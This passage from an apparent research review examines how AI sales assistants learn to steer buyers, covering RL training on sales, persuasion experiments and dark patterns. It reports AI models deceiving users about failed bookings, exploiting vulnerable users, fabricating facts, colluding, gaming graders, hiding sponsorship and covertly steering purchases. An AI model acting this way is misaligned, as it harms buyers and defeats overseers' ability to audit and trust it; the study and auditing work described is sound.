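Unlike scoring each reply separately, a reward at the end of the conversation gives the model an incentive to plan, because the credit for a question then depends on what happens after it. If R and γ are both 1 and only product A counts as a sale, the expected credit for a question is the chance that the customer ends up buying A. This is the seller's score S(x) from the previous section, and training can produce it even if no one specifies it.

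Suppose the vacuum cleaner assistant can ask "Is $150 a firm limit?", which raters give 0.9 for helpfulness, or "Does the hair get onto the sofa?", which they give 0.8. Suppose also that 20% of conversations with the budget question end in a sale, and 35% of those with the sofa question. Training on the separate scores favours the budget question, and training on sales favours the sofa question. (These numbers are invented.)

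Scoring each reply separately can still encourage planning if the scorer rates how far the reply advances the sale, because the scorer's forecast then replaces the model's. A reward at the end need not be commercial. A developer could reward the customer's satisfaction a month later, which would give the model the same reason to plan, but for the customer's benefit.

### Rewarding good replies and sales together

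Companies that train sales agents usually want both fluent replies and sales. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, trained an agent for Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, starting from a model that had learned from 31,000 real sales conversations. Simple rules score each reply, penalising repetition and copied scripts and favouring a length of about 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At the end, the whole conversation receives

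R = α · C − β · V

C is 1 if a language model judges that the customer converted, and 0 otherwise. V is the sum of penalties for prohibited terms and false promises, and α and β are the weights.

Because rewards for sales and rewards for reply scores differ in size, the larger can dominate training if they are simply added. Training uses the advantage, which is how much better a reply turned out than expected, and divides it by how much such results usually vary. Suppose the advantages from sales vary by 10 and those from reply scores by 0.5. Dividing their sum by its spread, about 10, shrinks the reply signal to 0.05, and the model stops learning to avoid repetition. Yang and colleagues' "dual-horizon" method divides each kind of advantage by its own spread before adding them, so both count equally.

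With simulated customers, their agent had a conversion rate of 24.44%, compared with 22.88% for GRPO, a standard training method, and 22.23% for the model before reinforcement learning. Removing the separate normalisation lowered the agent's rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Training on single turns instead of whole conversations reduced it by 2.8 points, to below the rate before reinforcement learning, even though each turn still received a conversion score. That fits the argument about planning, although the differences are small and Yang and colleagues give no margins of error.

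Compliance improved along with sales, from 59 to 67 on a scale where 100 means no violations. The penalty evidently helped, but it applies to forbidden words and false promises, so a model can ask a question that leaves out the cheaper product without being penalized. Yang and colleagues warn that their method could subtly influence customers without explicit consent.

### Training the seller and the customer together

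A seller model trained against one fixed simulated customer can learn that customer's quirks instead of learning to sell. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two models together, one as the car seller and one as the customer. The outcome of the call made up 80% of the seller's reward, and scores for individual turns made up the other 20%. The customer's reward depended on how realistically it behaved.

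GPT-5.5 then played new customers, each in three conversations with each seller. The jointly trained seller, a small model with 9 billion parameters, got the contact at least once from 89.6% of customers, compared with 84.6% for the best seller trained against a fixed customer and 62.8% for the same model before reinforcement learning. They got it in all three conversations from 23.8%, 19.6% and 4.8% of customers, respectively. When Wang and colleagues gave seller and customer a shared reward, the two models learned to collude, and success with new customers fell to 38.0%.

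The customer that GPT-5.5 played kept running scores between 0 and 1 for its willingness to continue, its trust and its patience. After each turn, a rubric told it how to adjust them. Some of the entries were:

| What the seller does | Willingness | Trust | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the main question concretely | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gives evidence the customer can check | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
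| Pushes lightly after answering | +0.02 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Prices vaguely or invents urgency | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Keeps asking after a clear refusal | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The rubric penalises a pushy seller. It has no entry for a question that draws attention away from a cheaper car, so this customer would not react to one. (During training, the customer model kept similar scores but set the changes itself.)

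Wang and colleagues do not describe any honesty term in the seller's reward. The rule against inventing facts appears only in the prompt, and the models broke it more often after reinforcement learning. The 9-billion-parameter model's fabrication rate rose from 2.5% to 8.5%, and a smaller version's rose from 10.3% to 28.6%.

### Learning what buyers will pay

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, used an even simpler reward. One seller bargains with three simulated buyers over three similar products taken from Amazon listings. Each buyer privately values each product at between 40% and 115% of its list price and can buy only one. The seller has seven turns in total, so it can't bargain at length with everyone. At the end it receives

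R = (sum of price − cost over products sold) / (sum of list price − cost over all products)

The reward doesn't count profit above the list price and has no term for honesty. Breaking a rule, for instance by quoting a price below cost or using the wrong message format, ends the episode with a reward of −1.

In one episode, a buyer offers $40 for a video recorder that costs the seller $42.07 and lists at $55.99. The seller declines and quotes prices for two more expensive recorders. The buyer offers $140 for one that cost the seller $55.99, and the seller accepts. That sale earns a reward of 0.30, whereas selling the cheap recorder at its full list price would have earned 0.05. The buyer valued the expensive recorder at $147.60 and so gained $7.60, but the reward would still have favoured selling it if the buyer had gained only a cent.

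During training, the seller learned to find out what each buyer would pay and to match buyers with products, though neither was specified in the reward. After training, it offered 84% of the most profitable pairings of buyer and product, up from 55%. It captured more of the available margin than GPT-5.4 (42.5% against 31.5%) but sold a smaller share of products (64.7% against 78.1%). Its deal rate fell early in training as it learned to refuse poor offers.

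Liu and colleagues' seller used what it learned to raise its own profit. It probed mostly through price offers in open bargaining, where the buyer knows the other side is selling. The experiment therefore shows that a profit reward can teach a model to draw out private information, but not that it teaches a model to steer buyers by asking about their needs.

### Learning from sales without retraining

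A system can also learn from its sales while the model itself stays the same. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, built a sales agent for 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, that keeps a written playbook of strategies. After each attempt, a language model judges whether the strategy or something outside the agent's control caused the result. Only results due to the strategy count toward its confidence score:

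confidence = (1 + successes) / (2 + attempts)

A new strategy starts with a score of 0.5, and one that has worked in 8 of 10 attempts has a score of 0.75. The agent keeps using strategies that score well and retires the rest.

This is the only one of these selling agents with a reported test on real customers. In a live experiment with more than 200,000 merchants, its conversion rate was 15.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of the same model with a simple prompt. The customers were businesses, which may be harder to influence than individual shoppers, or may have more to gain from repeated contact.

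### The value of stopping

A reward for sales can also teach a system when to stop. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, studied 11,627 calls by human salespeople at a European telecommunications firm. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 to follow each call silently and decide whether to end it. The best rule is to quit at time t if

q_t > w_t + E[V_{t+1}]

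Here q_t is the value of quitting now, w_t is the value of waiting a little longer (negative if delay is undesirable), and V_{t+1} is the value of the best decision available after that.

On past calls that the model had not trained on, letting it quit after 60 or 90 seconds would have cut total calling time by 36% and kept 130 of 132 sales. Spending the saved time on new calls would raise expected sales by 33%, or by 37% if the model could also quit after 30 seconds.

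This system stops pursuing customers who probably won't buy. A shop assistant can use the same rule to decide when to stop asking questions and recommend a product. Keeping a chatbot talking costs almost nothing, so its reason to stop asking is that the next answer might lose the sale, as in the two-product example.

### A goal that nobody asked for

The best-known experiment on unintended manipulation dates from 2024 and used small models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and several Gemma-2 models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The training was not designed to reward harm, but some of these users gave good ratings to bad advice.

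In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise that 2% from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

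In another setting, closer to commerce, an assistant's booking tool failed, and users rated the assistant badly when it told them so. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

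Williams and colleagues expected training over longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but they found no significant increase in exploratory runs of up to ten steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so the question remains open.

A milder version of the problem later appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

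Ratings could favour sales in a similar way. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an assistant's questions were more satisfied even though they accepted more faulty recommendations. Training a model on their satisfaction would reward it for asking questions without penalising it for faulty recommendations. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have a related problem, because they can change what their users want.

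More recent research shows that reinforcement learning can make a model follow whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If a model serves its users, both copies should write code in the style they believe users prefer.

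On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. In another test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

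None of these tasks involved selling, and OpenAI did not release these versions. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model may behave this way in one kind of task and not in another. Still, newer models show related behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. If a developer's grader counts completed sales, a model with this habit could prioritise the sale even when prompted to put the customer first.

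The researchers used invented documents because capable models can recognise a test. When the prompt itself stated what the grader wanted, some models treated it as a trap and sided with users. An auditor who writes a commercial incentive into a prompt to see how a model reacts could get a falsely reassuring result for the same reason.

### Sponsors that reach the model through its tools

A sponsor can also influence an assistant that has no commercial goal. Assistants search and shop by calling external tools, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Some tools include paid listings in their results. These listings enter the model's context, and its reply determines which ones the user sees and whether they are identified as ads.

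In a November 2026 search, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 openly accessible tool servers, or 0.57% (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). Of the 6,499 ads they collected, 9.3% carried an explicit label, and 42% did not disclose in any way that they were ads. For queries on the same subject, many tools returned different ads when the query showed an intention to buy.

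The study measured what the model received, not what it told users, so the effect on users is unknown. The effect could extend to the questions a model asks. An assistant that has just received a paid listing for a cordless vacuum cleaner may ask the customer whether a cord would annoy her. This isn't steering as defined here, because the goal is the sponsor's and not the model's, but the customer could end up with the same vacuum cleaner as if the model had steered her.

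### What an auditor can find

Anyone with access to a system prompt can read a goal written in it. Outside auditors usually lack that access, and they cannot rely on asking the model instead. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which models instructed to favour a sponsor concealed the sponsorship from users. Paid listings leave a trace in the tool's results, which the operator can record.

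When a model gets a sales goal from training, the developer's files should contain the reward function. If that function includes a term for conversions, it shows that the model had an incentive to sell, but not what the model learned to do in response. Liu and colleagues' reward contains only prices and costs, and nobody could tell from reading it that the seller would turn down an offer for a cheap recorder and quote prices for expensive ones. An auditor would learn more from Zhang and colleagues' playbook, because it describes each strategy in words.

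If the goal arose by accident, the prompt and the reward can both look harmless, and only the model's behaviour can reveal it. That behaviour may be hard to see. The therapist model in Williams and colleagues' study misbehaved with one user in fifty, so an auditor who tested it only with confident, independent users would have found nothing wrong.

Access to a model's training makes a large difference to whether auditors can find a hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports an exercise, also described by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in which four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team failed to discover it. That team could only exchange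 messages with the model, as would most outside auditors of a shop assistant.

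## What steering does to buyers, and whether they notice

A shopper is less able to detect steering than an outside auditor, because she sees only one conversation. Researchers can offer many people the same choice, tell the model to favour a product in some of the conversations, and count what people pick. In these experiments, models steered a large share of buyers towards the favoured product, and many of those buyers didn't notice. But the experiments mostly test what a model tells people about products, and none measures the effect of the model's questions alone.

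### How many buyers a model can move

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on shopping. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. The software randomly marked as sponsored one in five of the books it showed, so a reader choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

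One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2. Each catalogue search returned five books, one of them sponsored, and the assistant displayed them in a row.

The four chat groups differed in how the assistant treated the sponsored book. In the placement group, it put that book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the persuasion group, the assistant wrote the descriptions, with system prompt instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal this. The same instructions applied in the labelled group, but people saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the book. In the hidden group, the assistant had instructions to persuade people so subtly that they wouldn't suspect anything,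 and to keep all the descriptions about the same length.

The table gives the results, including those of a survey and a cash offer that followed the shopping.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
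| Chat, persuasion with label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference to what people chose. Telling the model to persuade them added 34 percentage points. The two chat conditions also differed in who wrote the book descriptions. That probably matters little, because a model without a sponsor would have had no reason to write better descriptions for randomly picked books.

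The 34 points show what these models could do under a blunt instruction. The prompt also told them that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made them more willing to comply. All five models persuaded people, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between them, but with about 80 people per model in each condition they could have missed large ones. In the persuasion condition, 48% of GPT-5.2's readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 68% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may persuade better or refuse such prompts more often.

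An earlier experiment used GPT-4, a much older model. In January 2024, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in Britain talk to an assistant for up to ten minutes about two Haruki Murakami novels (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). The researchers prompted the assistant to favour one novel without lying. Participants then said which they would buy, but didn't buy either.

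Werner and colleagues report that about 36% of participants would switch books if the assistant favoured the other one. That figure overstates the steering effect as defined here because it compares an assistant pushing one book with an assistant pushing the other. Compared with a neutral assistant, the effects of the two pushes add up to 36 points, an average of 18 points each.

In one transcript from Werner and colleagues, a reader says he likes fantasy and crime novels, which suits *Kafka on the Shore*, but the assistant is promoting *Norwegian Wood*. It admits that the other book is closer to his taste, then asks a leading question: "It's always exciting to venture outside our usual genres, don't you think?" He agrees, and the assistant recommends *Norwegian Wood* as a match for his adventurous spirit, using the technique of small agreements described in the earlier section on questions.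 According to ratings by language models, the assistant asked about preferences in 83% of conversations, but Werner and colleagues did not test how much the questions contributed.

### Whether buyers notice

After the shopping task, Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of all the books they had been offered and marked the ones they thought the assistant had favoured. The detection score is the share of marked books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero.

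The score of 17.9% in the persuasion condition is the product of two figures. Only 22.3% of people reported bias, but those who did usually knew which book the assistant was pushing, since on average 80.1% of the books they marked were sponsored.

On the search page, where the ranking had hardly any effect, 11.7% of people still reported bias, and their guesses about which books the page favoured were little better than chance. With hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and the difference was not statistically significant. A customer survey would have given a shop little reason to suspect the hidden assistant, even though the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 14 percentage points higher with it than with placement.

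People noticed much more often in the GPT-4 experiment, where 61% correctly said that the assistant was trying to influence them, and nearly all of those also knew in which direction. But Werner and colleagues had told everyone beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred some books to others, and paid a bonus for correct answers. The experiment also had no group with a neutral assistant, so we can't tell how many people would have reported influence even without steering. How often people report influence evidently depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

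The assistant shifted people's choices even when they noticed it was trying to influence them, though probably less than when they didn't.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), which also used older models, Tang and colleagues studied ads woven into a chatbot's replies. Their 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. People struggled to spot the ads and rated replies with unlabelled ads more highly. Once participants learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive. The study measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases, but it suggests that a company judging hidden ads by user ratings alone might conclude that users like them.

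### Labels and warnings

Warnings and labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the readers in the book experiment still chose a sponsored book when given both. The share was 55.5%, compared with 61.2% without them. This difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 15 percentage points to an increase of 4.

Only 39.9% of people in the labelled group reported bias, even though they were shown the label. The others may have missed it, or seen it and not thought of open promotion as "bias". Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but did not apply it to the assistant's arguments. The assistant sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

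A vaguer warning did no better in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Investors chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. One fund paid out more whatever the market did, but working out which one took some arithmetic. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, raised this to 87% when prompted to promote the better fund and lowered it to 34% when prompted to promote the worse one.

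Greubel and colleagues told other investors that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice. These investors followed the chatbot's advice just as much. They had reason to be suspicious, but they weren't told which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way the advice might be biased.

In the same study, human advisers on commission also swayed investors, but less than the bank's chatbot did. When promoting the worse fund, the chatbot got about 14 percentage points more investors to choose it than the human advisers did. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants. Greubel and colleagues tested a smaller group of professional advisers, who came closer to the chatbot but still persuaded fewer investors.

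In both the book and fund experiments, people who received a warning gave the assistant's advice only slightly less weight. This weakens the case for relying on labels with Sponsored Agents and similar products. However, neither experiment tested a label that stayed visible over weeks of use, when people might learn what it means.

### Playing down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. They defined eleven tactics, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. They then had three language models look for these tactics in every book description in the 1,207 persuasion conversations, and counted a tactic only if all three agreed it was present. Finally, they compared how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and of other books.

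In the persuasion condition, the models used superlatives or emotional praise 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, and tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They added caveats about the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

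Playing down the other books predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored one. With the other tactics held constant, people were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about every rival but never about the sponsored book than when it hedged about all of them equally. Flat descriptions of rivals added 19 points on the same scale and appeals to the reader's tastes added 12, while praise had no significant effect.

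These figures are correlations, because the models chose their tactics in response to each reader. Suppose a reader asks for a short, funny novel, and the sponsored book is the only one of the five that fits. The model can truthfully warn that the others are long or grim, but the reader would probably have chosen the sponsored book anyway. The caveats would then correlate with the choice even if they had no effect on it.

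The result for praise is also less informative than it looks, because nearly every sponsored book was praised, leaving almost no conversations without praise for comparison. When Salvi and colleagues controlled for writing style, such as length and confidence, no individual tactic remained statistically significant. An experiment that told some models to hedge and others to praise would show whether praise has an effect.

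Playing down rivals is still a plausible way to steer, and it is hard to spot. Each caveat can be true, and nobody reading one book's description can tell that another book got a more favorable one. A question such as "Would a cord annoy you?" can have a similar effect, because it brings up a drawback of the cheaper vacuum cleaner without describing that vacuum cleaner. The book experiment can't show whether such questions work, because the researchers coded the book descriptions and not the assistant's questions. It also covered a single shopping session and one kind of product, with prices between $3 and $10.

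### More manipulation, but not always more influence

An assistant that uses more manipulative tactics does not reliably change more minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. One version of its prompt contained only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Another told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

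In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the prompt asked for them, and 8.8% did when it gave only the goal. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, and in the investment task both also got more people than the cards did to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. The two versions did not differ significantly on either measure. The tactics did strengthen people's existing leanings about investments and change more people's minds about supplements.

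People were less likely to move toward the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, the opposite of what most research on frightening messages would lead us to expect. This is only a correlation, since the model may have turned to these tactics when people were already resisting.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) had found something similar with an older model. Its 233 participants faced invented financial and emotional decisions and talked to a neutral adviser, an adviser with a hidden objective, or an adviser with a hidden objective and a set of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, about 36% of people with the neutral adviser moved toward options the researchers classed as harmful, compared with 62% with the hidden objective alone and 60% with the tactics as well.

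In both studies the goal seems to have mattered more than the tactics, which is a problem for anyone who tries to detect steering by counting manipulative phrases. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, none of which concerns which questions a model asks. The conversation with the cat owner would probably have contained none of them.

Akbulut and colleagues' supplement task comes closest to shopping, because people could spend part of their bonus on a trial of the product. Neither version of the model got significantly more people to pay than the cards did. The researchers suggest that the cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model repetitive on health. A model that persuades people about books or funds may not do as well with every product.

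### Whether steered buyers are worse off

Salvi and colleagues offered each person $1 in place of the book they had chosen, to test how much they valued it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. People in the persuasion conditions were also about as confident as everyone else that the book suited them. The researchers conclude that the models had convinced people rather than just pressured them into a choice.

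This is a serious argument that steering did little harm. If the assistant had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar instead of the book. The data make it unlikely that persuasion lowered the share who kept their book by more than about 5 percentage points compared with search.

But steering could do readers little harm in this experiment. The sponsored book was picked at random from five that matched the reader's request, all drawn from lists of popular books, so on average it should have suited the reader about as well as the others. Readers also weren't paying for the book, so a higher price cost them nothing. A real sponsor might pay for promotion because its product is more expensive, or because people don't choose it on their own.

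A buyer's valuation is also a poor measure of harm when the assistant may have changed it. Someone who has just read an enthusiastic description will probably value the book more for a while, whether or not she later enjoys it.

In the fund experiment, the fees and the amount invested determined which option was worse. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 100 units per period, A leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units per period before growth, and B leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2. Market growth multiplies both by the same factor, so A always returns about 2% less for this investor. For someone investing 45 units per period, A is the better fund.

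When it was not told to promote either fund, the same model identified the better one 99% of the time. An honest assistant would therefore presumably have led about 87% of investors to the better fund, as the chatbot did when its prompt favoured that fund. Promoting the worse fund cost 53 in every 100 investors money compared with an honest assistant, and about 30 compared with no advice. The loss was small for most amounts invested, but Greubel and colleagues point out that small differences in annual fees add up to large sums over thirty years of saving. Asking these investors whether they were happy with their choice would probably not have revealed the loss, since more than a third chose the worse fund even without advice.

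Evidence of harm is weaker when people shop with real money. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people toward more expensive items. The last group spent over a euro more on average, about 7% of the budget, and their purchases had no better user ratings.

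In an article for ProMarket, Zac and Gal quote an AI asking a person shopping for a black T-shirt, "wouldn't you want to go for something that feels a little more premium?" They report that people did not detect the manipulation, although those using AI trusted it less than others trusted ordinary search.

Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending, partly by showing people well-known brands instead of best sellers, so the instruction to steer explains only part of the extra euro. User ratings are also a rough measure of quality. A more expensive T-shirt might last longer, as the assistant claimed in another conversation, without getting a higher rating.

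The cost of steering to buyers depends on how many of them it leads to a different choice and how much each of those buyers loses. In the vacuum cleaner example, the goal changed what 25 in 100 shoppers chose. If each of them paid $290 instead of $140 and the extra features were worth nothing to them, the average loss across all 100 would be $37.50. If the features were worth the extra $150, the loss would be zero, but the steering effect would still be 25 points. The equal keep rates in the book experiment fit the second case, and the fund experiment is closer to the first.

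Some people would object to covert steering even if it left them no worse off. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of manipulation and harm in the process, which bypasses a person's ability to reason about a choice whether or not the choice turns out well.

The book experiment offers some evidence of how buyers feel about being steered. After the cash offer, Salvi and colleagues told everyone which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, including the one with labels. It fell by 3 points in the placement condition and by a statistically insignificant 1 point in the search condition.

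In the persuasion condition without a label, about 152 of 404 people had kept their book, and 26 of them, about one in six, then gave it up for the same dollar. On the search page, 10 of the roughly 133 people who had kept their book did the same. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, but learning about the steering evidently led others to value a book they had just chosen at less than a dollar.

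## What research on dark patterns contributes

Online shops used website design to steer customers long before they had chatbots. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for such designs in 2010. Researchers have since counted dark patterns, measured their effects and studied how they build up from one screen to the next. The research on how they build up is the closest to studying a sequence of questions in a conversation.

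### What makes a design a dark pattern

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines dark patterns as interface designs that benefit a service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose alternatives. Like the steering effect, this definition compares what people do with what they would otherwise have done. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) adds the condition that designers must "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users, which would exclude a model that learned to steer by accident.

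Mathur and colleagues also ask whether each design puts unequal burdens on the choices it offers, hides its own effect, creates false beliefs (including by omission), hides or delays necessary information, or restricts the available choices.

The vacuum cleaner conversation fits this scheme only partly. Its effect was hidden if the customer didn't realise that the questions favoured one product, and the price appeared only after she had agreed to a description of the machine. But Mathur and colleagues compare burdens only between choices that the interface explicitly presents. The assistant never presented a choice between keeping to $150 and spending more, so its failure to ask about her budget would not count as an unequal burden.

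### Counting dark patterns on shopping sites

To find out how common dark patterns are, Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that opened product pages, put items in the cart and went on to the checkout, saving the text at each step. It collected about 13 million pieces of text from 53,180 product pages on 11,286 shopping sites. Removing duplicates left 1.3 million. Software grouped these into 10,277 clusters of similar wording, which the researchers searched by hand for dark patterns.

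The researchers found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those studied, and popular sites were more likely to have them. The most common were messages about low stock (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other shoppers were doing (313). To check the timers and other changing messages, the program returned every four hours for five days. An offer that restarted after expiring had a false deadline. The researchers found deceptive practices of this kind on 183 sites.

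The true share of sites with dark patterns is probably higher, because the program read only text and visited only some pages. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout from 66 of them.

The method works well for phrases that many shops repeat, such as "only 2 left". It found just nine trick questions, which use confusing wording to steer the answer. "Would a cord annoy you?" is clearly worded, so nothing in its wording would cause a search of this kind to flag it.

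### How much they change what people choose

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran randomised experiments in which they offered American adults a plan for data protection and identity theft. One group could accept or decline immediately. In the mild version, the first screen recommended accepting, and the only alternative was "other options", so declining took further steps. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people had to stay on for ten seconds each, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

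Strahilevitz later presented the acceptance rates to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2022):

| Design | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The mild design raised acceptance by 15 percentage points and the aggressive one by 31, or by 14 and 26 if people who quit count as refusals. Counting them that way lowers acceptance of the aggressive design from 42% to 37%, which implies that roughly one in eight people quit. The aggressive design, unlike the mild one, also angered people. A shop that wants its customers to return therefore has reason to prefer mild methods. Less educated participants were especially susceptible to the mild design.

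In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual techniques. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tedious to refuse worked particularly well, but telling people to act now did not increase acceptance. The urgency messages common on shopping sites may therefore be among the less effective dark patterns.

A field experiment on cookie banners had similar results. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly changed the banners they saw while browsing. In their preliminary results, hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect on consent, while changing only the banner's appearance had smaller effects. A chatbot has little control over colours and buttons, but it can easily leave out an option until the customer asks for it.

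### Screens that add up to an obstacle

Most studies of dark patterns examine single screens. Gray, Mildner and Gairola (2025), in *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"*, developed a method for tracking dark patterns over time and demonstrated it on Amazon Prime's cancellation process, which Amazon called Iliad internally.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime in June 2023. According to the FTC (2023) complaint, joining took one or two clicks and cancelling on a computer took at least six. The customer opened the Prime page and its membership menu, chose "End Membership", and then had to get through three more pages:

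| Where the customer was | What Amazon showed | What moved the cancellation forward |
|---|---|---|
| Membership menu | Share your benefits, get a reminder before renewal, end membership | "End Membership", which ended nothing yet |
| First page | A summary of the customer's use of Prime, links to deals, films and music, and buttons to keep the benefits or get a reminder | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Second page | Cheaper ways to pay, a warning about lost offers, and the same two alternatives | "Continue to Cancel" |
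| Third page | A reminder, keeping the membership, a pause, ending it on the renewal date, or ending it at once | "End Now", at the bottom |

A fair business could do almost any of these things. A summary shows customers what they would lose, a cheaper plan may suit them better, and a pause is useful to someone who is going away. Asking customers to confirm prevents accidental cancellations.

The problem is the sequence of pages. By the last page, a customer who had already said she wanted to leave had seen the reminder option four times and the option to stay three times. If she clicked on a deal, a film or a discount, she left the cancellation process and had to start again.

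Gray and colleagues examine such a process at three levels. Within a page, they look for patterns that occur together, such as a prominent button beside a warning about lost benefits. Across pages, they record which patterns persist or return. At the level of the whole service, they compare how easy it was to join Amazon's service with how hard it was to find out how to leave. An analyst has to look beyond one page to see unnecessary steps or repeated requests, which Gray and colleagues call nagging.

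At each level, the analyst names the patterns from a standard list, identifies the parts of the interface that produce them, and describes how they interact. A pattern can also come from something missing, such as a link the customer needs and can't find.

A hypothetical example shows how small obstacles add up. If 10% of the people who reach each of the three pages give up there, about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of those who want to cancel will succeed. More than a quarter will fail, even though each page looks fairly harmless on its own. If the repetition wears people down, more than 10% will give up at the later pages.

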